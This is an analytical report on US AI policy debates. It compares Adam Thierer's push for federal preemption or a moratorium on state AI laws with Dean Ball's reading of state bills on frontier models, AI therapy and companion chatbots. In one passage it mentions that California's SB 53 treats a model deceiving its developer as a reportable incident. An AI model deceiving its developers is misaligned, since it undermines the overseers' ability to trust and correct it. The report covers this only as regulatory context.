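Thierer proposes that Congress either preempt state AI laws outright or declare a "learning period moratorium" that pauses new rules while policymakers study which problems need them. R Street first proposed the pause in May 2024, and Thierer described it in April 2025 as covering new federal rules as well as new state and local ones. He supported the House version even though it was harsher on states. It would have stopped them from enforcing AI laws they had already passed, while leaving Congress and federal agencies free to regulate.

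Thierer's favourite precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states and cities from placing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out online commerce. The ban was to last three years, according to R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*. Congress made it permanent in 2016. Thierer credits this act and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 with helping American companies dominate the internet.

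Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis and the only witness at the hearing who opposed broad preemption, couldn't think of a case in which Congress had blocked state laws without supplying a national one. The 1998 act is such a case, but a narrow one. It dealt only with taxes, and states kept regulating the internet in other ways. Richards listed what the country would have lost if Congress had banned state internet regulation in 2000, including laws on data breaches, website privacy policies and facial recognition. The act also began as a temporary pause and became permanent, which is what opponents fear would happen with a moratorium.

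Richards called broad preemption "reckless" in the legal sense of disregarding an obvious risk. He argued that AI will certainly cause harm but nobody can predict what kind, so states need room to respond.

Thierer answers that states would keep every law that doesn't single out AI, including their laws on consumer protection, civil rights, fraud and defective products. He would also let them decide how their own police, schools and election offices use AI. Hester and Marcus had claimed that the moratorium would undo all state privacy law. Frazier and Thierer made the good point in reply that California's main privacy act, for example, applies to any business that handles enough personal data, whatever technology it uses.

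The line between general and AI-specific law is harder to draw than this suggests. Frazier and Thierer advised a state worried about AI discrimination in lending to strengthen its discrimination law "for all automated decision-making systems" rather than regulate AI specifically. But the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, which it defined to include ordinary statistical models, so it might have blocked the strengthened law anyway. To avoid that, the state would probably have had to put the same duties on human loan officers.

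Preemption could also block lawsuits. Representative Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, noted that the Supreme Court had interpreted a federal ban on state "requirements" for medical devices to cover the common law, the judge-made rules under which people sue for negligence. Parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths were in the room. Thierer said that generally applicable laws would be exempt. He expected many lawsuits and said "we should throw the book at bad actors". Whether negligence claims would survive depends on the statute's wording, and the subcommittee's Republican chair, Darrell Issa, agreed that any preemption bill had to protect them.

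### How far the two sides disagree

By the end of the hearing, Thierer and Richards were closer in their views than their opening statements had suggested. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked Richards how a company could cope if one state required no tests of a model, another required 27 and a third required 35. Richards said that would be "very challenging". He said he opposed only broad preemption and would welcome a sensible federal AI law that overrode state laws.

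Lieu had already asked Thierer what Congress should regulate now that the moratorium had failed. Thierer suggested building on ideas from the states, "including in California, and New York". Although he wants to stop those states from legislating, he was conceding that their bills contained ideas Congress could use.

Thierer's testimony sets out what he would preempt:

- **Frontier models.** Congress would bar state rules on them and leave their safety to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
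- **Algorithmic discrimination.** States could punish discrimination after it happens but couldn't require audits or impact assessments beforehand.
- **Everything else.** NIST and CAISI would lead a working group to settle common definitions, for example for state laws on child safety.

That plan relies heavily on two small agencies. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who shares Thierer's dislike of European-style rules, said federal staff cuts had "eviscerated" NIST and doubted that it could do the work.

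The biggest remaining disagreement is whether to settle the federal rules before preempting state laws. Frazier and Thierer wrote in May that the details of any federal rules were "secondary" to taking regulatory power away from states. Most of their critics want to see the federal rules first. Even Issa said that preemption without a solution "would not be well received".

Some conservatives want states to keep more power even after Congress acts. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) argues that state AI laws show Americans increasingly agree on how to govern the technology. MultiState's breakdown helps his case, since few of the 2025 laws bind developers. But the companion chatbot laws show that states can agree on goals and still impose different duties.

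The Institute for Family Studies (2026) points to a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as a better model for preemption. Her bill would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers than the federal ones. Thierer instead wants a federal law that sets a ceiling on what states can require.

### Thierer's position in 2026

In June 2026, reporters described a possible deal between the White House and large technology companies, in which the companies would support several online safety bills in return for some preemption of state AI laws. Although Thierer favors preemption, he and his colleague Josh Withrow rejected the deal in R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). They argued that the Kids Online Safety Act would violate the First Amendment by letting the government decide which speech is harmful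 to minors, and that the App Store Accountability Act would violate it by forcing app stores to check every user's age.

They also expected the preemption to be poor, and feared a "Swiss cheese" version that would leave existing state laws standing, allow many new ones and add federal rules on top. A bill like Blackburn's would face much the same objection. The deal was meant to appeal to the largest AI companies, so Thierer's refusal is good evidence that he isn't simply arguing for whatever they want.

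The Obernolte-Trahan draft came out a week earlier, on June 4. It has much in its favour by the standards of Thierer's testimony. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and give CAISI a basis in law. It would also leave states free to regulate many uses of AI, as Thierer had proposed.

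But the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to be audited by organisations that CAISI licenses, with fines of $1 million per violation. Frazier and Thierer's main complaint about the RAISE Act was a yearly audit. A single federal audit would spare labs from finding a different auditor in each state, but it is hard to call it the "light-touch" regulation that Thierer prefers. The draft also seems to do little about state rules on companies that use AI to make decisions, which were the second thing he wanted Congress to preempt.

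Thierer wants national rules for AI, but only light ones. In August he told the Washington Post, "We're now in the worst of all worlds," and blamed arbitrary decisions by the executive branch, a Congress unable to pass anything and 1,800 state bills. The quotation appears in R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026). In September, R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which he wrote with Nicholas Thielman, condemned that federal bill as comprehensive government control of AI.

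In *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI*, which the R Street Institute published the day after the 2026 midterms, Thierer predicted that a Democratic Congress would investigate the White House rather than pass a comprehensive AI law. He expects states to fill the gap with more laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and to start regulating robots. He also expects moratoriums on data centers to become more burdensome.

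The first bills for 2027 fit this forecast, since Texas lawmakers have already filed some on algorithmic pricing and data centers. Thierer's account of 2026 is less accurate. He wrote that the patchwork of AI laws "ballooned" during that year's sessions, but Brennen's half-year count shows slightly fewer new AI laws than in 2025, and 28 new data center laws compared with 27 the year before. States are still adding AI laws, but no faster than before, even though lawmakers introduced far more bills.

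## Dean Ball's reading of the bills in Hyperdimensional

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, wants federal preemption, as Thierer does, but thinks most of the 1,000 state AI bills are harmless. He concentrates on the text of the bills that worry him.

Ball began his career in state and local policy at the Manhattan Institute and later worked at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to his *Biography*. From April to August 2025 he was a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan. On July 6, 2026, he joined OpenAI to lead Strategic Futures, a new policy team. He still held that post in late October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He remains a nonresident senior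 fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

Hyperdimensional grew out of a grant to write a column on AI, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where Ball is a board member. The articles are free, and some readers pay to support them. In January 2026 Ball added a $7,500 yearly subscription for firms, which buys an hour of private conversation with him each quarter.

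When Ball announced his move to OpenAI in *That Untravell'd World*, he promised that nobody there would approve or edit the newsletter, though he might have to stay silent on lawsuits and unreleased products. *Dean Ball*, a critical profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, notes that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and calls preemption one of its main lobbying priorities. But Ball favoured preemption long before he took the job. *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, published in From the New World, describes a federal bill he co-wrote during the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 to block state laws like it. His job at OpenAI is therefore a better reason for caution about what he has written since June 2026 than about his earlier work.

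### How he reads a bill

Ball usually asks what a bill's definitions cover, whether anyone could comply and who would enforce it. *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), for example, covers Missouri's HB 1747, which would require a label on any image, video or audio file that someone creates or modifies with AI and then shares. The bill defines AI so broadly that he thinks an aggressive attorney general could apply it to a camera's autofocus. New York's AB 1456 would make insurers submit the "algorithms and training data sets" behind AI systems that judge whether care is medically necessary. An insurer that uses GPT-5.2 would have to hand over OpenAI's training data, which it presumably doesn't have.

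This method is good for finding drafting mistakes but less useful for predicting how a regulator will behave, because Ball tends to assume the harshest plausible reading. It also can't show which bills will pass. In the same essay, Ball attacked child-safety bills in Florida, Missouri and Tennessee, including one that would have made it a felony to train a model able to form an emotional relationship with a user. Tobey and colleagues' September list of twelve states with companion chatbot laws includes none of those three. It does include Washington for HB 2225, which Ball had recommended as a better starting point.

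### From one template to many

In February 2025 Ball was worried about a single type of bill, the algorithmic discrimination bill like Colorado's. *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025) lists twelve states that were considering one. Under these bills, a business that used AI as a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", such as hiring or lending, would have to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment. Ball asked whether that would include an employer who advertises a job on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees the post, and concluded that nobody knew.

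Ball's evidence that the bills borrowed from Europe is strong. Virginia's bill and the EU's AI Act list the same four exemptions in nearly the same words, starting with systems meant to "perform a narrow procedural task". His cost estimate is weaker. It comes from a pre-ChatGPT study of the EU law that put compliance at 5–15% of a company's AI spending, and 17% at most. The state bills varied in whom they covered, and some exempted small businesses.

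Ball wasn't sure that anyone could stop these bills, but by August they had failed almost everywhere. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protections against algorithmic discrimination in 2026.

After leaving the White House, Ball returned to the subject in *What's up with the States?* (August 2025). He called the figure of 1,000 bills accurate but said most merely ordered studies, punished malicious deepfakes or did something similar. He considered "several dozen" to be "substantively regulatory", close to what Steven Adler had found. Ball didn't publish a list, so nobody can check his count. It is far below the 295 bills that Gluck and colleagues counted as putting obligations on industry, probably because Ball sets aside duties he considers minor or redundant.

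By January 2026 Ball had changed his mind about the volume of bills. There were now too many substantive ones for him to cover one by one, and they took different approaches even to the same subject. He had also lost patience with the word "transparency", which lawmakers were using for everything from short labels to disclosure of a model's full training data.

### Why therapy laws alarmed him more than frontier laws

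Ball's August essay compares two laws on AI therapy with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which were then bills. He finds the therapy laws much more alarming, even though the two bills deal with catastrophes.

Nevada's AB 406 stops schools from using AI to do the work of a counselor, psychologist or social worker, which Ball could accept. But the law also forbids developers to state or imply that their systems can provide professional mental health care. Illinois's HB 1806 bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Illinois law defines therapy as services designed "to diagnose, treat, or improve an individual's mental health or behavioral health", and Ball says Nevada has a similar provision.

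Ball imagines a user who tells a chatbot, "I am feeling depressed and lonely today. Help me improve my mood." On his reading, both states want the chatbot to refuse. He can't see how a company could comply even if it monitored every conversation, which the laws would encourage it to do. The developer of an open-source model, which people can run on their own computers, couldn't monitor conversations at all.

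That reading depends on the words "designed to". A general-purpose chatbot isn't obviously designed to improve anyone's mental health, and a court could limit the Illinois law to products offered as therapy. But the definition doesn't require that narrower reading, so a cautious company might block the answer anyway.

The law's supporters had a different concern, that chatbots would replace therapists. Mario Treto Jr., head of the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), said people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals" (quoted in Open Minds, *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*). The state's social workers' association said the law would protect clients, especially children, from unregulated chatbots (NASW-IL, *Governor Pritzker Signs Groundbreaking HB1806*, 2025). Therapists can still use AI for scheduling, billing, record-keeping and analysis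 of anonymised data, according to Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First in the Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*. Legislators passed the bill unanimously.

Ball replies that many Americans already use chatbots for something like therapy, and some of them can't afford a therapist. He expects the laws to drive this use "into the dark" and to make companies less honest about it. This is his best argument, though he offers no evidence on whether chatbots help or harm these people.

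He also suspects that the laws exist to protect therapists from competition, and compares them to the protection schemes of organised crime. Some evidence supports the suspicion, though not the comparison. On the page announcing the Illinois law, NASW-IL invites social workers to join because membership helps it push for legislation that "supports and protects the profession". But a law can protect both a profession and its patients, and one of Ball's readers replied that AI companies are an interest group too. Ball also expects officials to pursue wealthy companies. The maximum fine for a violation is $10,000, according to IDFPR (2025), which would matter little to a large company unless the state counted each conversation as a separate violation.

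A narrower law can avoid most of Ball's objections. He thought Utah's HB 452 looked more reasonable because it covers only chatbots marketed as therapy. He mistakenly believed it hadn't passed. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) discusses Utah's rules alongside those of Illinois and Nevada. Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since July 2026, bars AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), so a chatbot there can still try to cheer someone up.

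Ball preferred SB 53 and the RAISE Act because their drafters mostly understood what developers can do. Under both laws, a large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety protocol, but doesn't need a regulator's approval. He also liked that the laws spare startups.

Ball worried, though, that future legislatures could easily turn the bills' light duties into heavy ones. He also feared a flood of reports, because California's definition of a reportable incident included a model deceiving its developer. The version of SB 53 he read required yearly audits from 2030, which he worried would become a box-checking exercise. California dropped the audit requirement before the bill became law.

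### Three possible outcomes, tested on 2026

In his January 2026 essay, Ball describes three ways state lawmaking can develop. States may converge on nearly identical laws. They may settle on a handful of frameworks, in which case the strictest usually becomes the national standard, as he says happened with data privacy. Or they may produce a true patchwork, a term he uses more narrowly than usual to mean rules too different to sort into a few groups. He thought this outcome was "perhaps even likely" for AI.

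State laws on frontier models have come closest to converging. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. The yearly audits that Illinois added fit Ball's second outcome better than his first, because a lab that has to satisfy Illinois will effectively follow the strictest state's rule.

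OpenAI first opposed SB 315 and then endorsed it as part of what it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, explained that states would pass matching laws until these amounted to a national standard, which Congress could then adopt. He warned that without discipline, states would add further provisions and create a patchwork of different rules.

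Alina Maria Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a super PAC that wants to override state rules. She argued that the company cares less about which level of government makes the rules than about who writes them. Her criticism suggests a limit to the convergence. OpenAI can comfortably endorse laws built around safety documents it already publishes, but it has less reason to welcome state laws that would make it change its products.

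Companion chatbots are a harder test. In June, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) described a "growing consensus" among twelve states on three themes (AI reminders, crisis procedures and protection for minors), but it listed only eleven states. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) also counted eleven at the time, and Hawaii has since become the twelfth. Brennen counts 14 laws from 2026 alone because he includes similar laws on other chatbots.

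Five states require a reminder every three hours for all users, and four require one only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. A company could comply in all eleven states by following the Connecticut and Washington schedule everywhere, which is Ball's second outcome.

To follow that schedule, though, a company has to know which users are minors. Some states require companies to check or estimate users' ages, while others apply the protections to everyone so that no check is necessary. Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight. The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Eichen and Leong found three approaches, the broadest of which covers almost any public chatbot that mainly simulates human conversation. Three approaches are few enough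 to sort, so these differences aren't a patchwork in Ball's sense, but a company's product could easily be covered in Nebraska and exempt elsewhere.

State laws on pricing and employment look more like the patchwork Ball feared. Maryland banned prices based on individual consumers' data, and Connecticut and Nebraska passed other limits on AI-driven pricing. Colorado and Connecticut will require employers to disclose AI use in hiring, while California has required human review before an AI system can lead to a dismissal. These laws are few and recent, so it is too early to tell whether other states will copy one of them.

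The drop in the number of states passing AI laws in early 2026 may mean fewer sets of rules, but it is weak evidence about any of this, because two states with incompatible laws cause more trouble than ten with the same law. So far, Ball's prediction looks too pessimistic for the two subjects that drew the most attention, frontier models and chatbots.

### His proposal for preemption

In autumn 2025, Ball published his own plan for a federal law in the essay *Be It Enacted*, with a draft statute attached. The statute would create two permanent disclosure duties. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a "model specification", a document describing how they intend the model to behave, and explain any changes they make for children.

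In return, states would lose some of their power for three years, though much less than under the 2025 moratorium.

| | House moratorium, 2025 | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten years | Three years |
| State laws blocked | Almost all AI-specific laws | AI laws on pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health, if they bind developers |
| New federal rules | None | Two disclosure duties |
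| What states keep | Laws that don't single out AI | The same, plus rules on how professionals, schools and agencies use AI |

Under Ball's plan, a state could still decide how licensed therapists use AI, and Nevada could keep AI out of its school counselors' jobs. But no state could pass a new law like the part of HB 1806 that applies to chatbot developers. The companion chatbot laws would be harder to classify. Their reminders are a disclosure mandate and their crisis procedures probably count as mental health rules, but a ban on sexual conversations with minors doesn't clearly belong to any of the four subjects.

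In January 2026, Ball claimed that his proposal would have preempted "almost literally every law" covered in his essay that month, but the proposal as he had described it was too narrow to do that. The essay includes a Washington bill on how schools use AI, which he had said states could pass, and a Rhode Island bill that mainly regulates insurers.

Ball raises a serious objection that he credits to the lawyer Charlie Bullock: preemption works best where people already agree on the right rules, and they don't yet agree on rules for AI. LawAI, a legal research group, similarly argues that deciding now who should regulate AI is like furnishing an office building before anyone has drawn the blueprints. Ball answers that the technology is too new for most legislation, and that letting states go ahead is also a gamble. This answer is more persuasive for his three-year pause than it would be for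 a ten-year moratorium, but Congress could extend the pause, as it did with the 1998 ban on internet taxes.

Ball also leaves harm to the common law, which compensates people only after they have been hurt. Supporters of the therapy laws want to prevent the harm. A published model specification might help parents choose a safer chatbot, but it wouldn't force a developer to make one.

### From blocking state laws to copying them

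By June 2026 Ball wanted Congress to adopt some of the state laws. In *What Should Be Done*, published shortly before he started at OpenAI, he wrote that "it would be good to federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. He said people in and around the Trump administration had been mistaken to treat state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophic AI risk, and he regretted not having opposed this more forcefully when he worked in the White House.

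He also proposed that government-certified private auditors check whether labs follow their own safety plans. He had worried about box-checking audits the previous August, but he had also suggested government-authorised private certifiers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under that proposal, labs that opted in would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In June he left open whether certification should be mandatory or come with rewards such as legal protection.

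An auditor who checks a lab against its own plan can't do much if the plan is weak. Ball accepts this criticism but says nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, and that the labs are in the best position to start. He expects the auditors to learn enough to help develop common standards within a few years.

Ball called the Obernolte-Trahan draft "very close" to his proposal. OpenAI also praised the draft, and Ball acknowledged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broadly supported the idea of outside verification. He insisted that the essay was his own, and his earlier paper makes that claim credible. But a system built on the labs' own safety plans would suit his new employer better than one in which regulators wrote the standards.

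Since joining OpenAI, Ball has written more about how AI could concentrate power than about state bills. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), he accepts that a small set of serious risks requires collective action but wants to keep that action as narrow as possible.

States are starting to build the audit system he wants from Congress. California lawmakers passed two bills in 2026 that create independent verification organisations and require auditors to register by 2029, according to MultiState. Governor Gavin Newsom brought the deadline for the verification framework forward to May 2027. If California and Illinois recognise the same auditors and standards, Congress will have a working model to copy. If they don't, labs could face the duplicate audits that Frazier and Thierer predicted.
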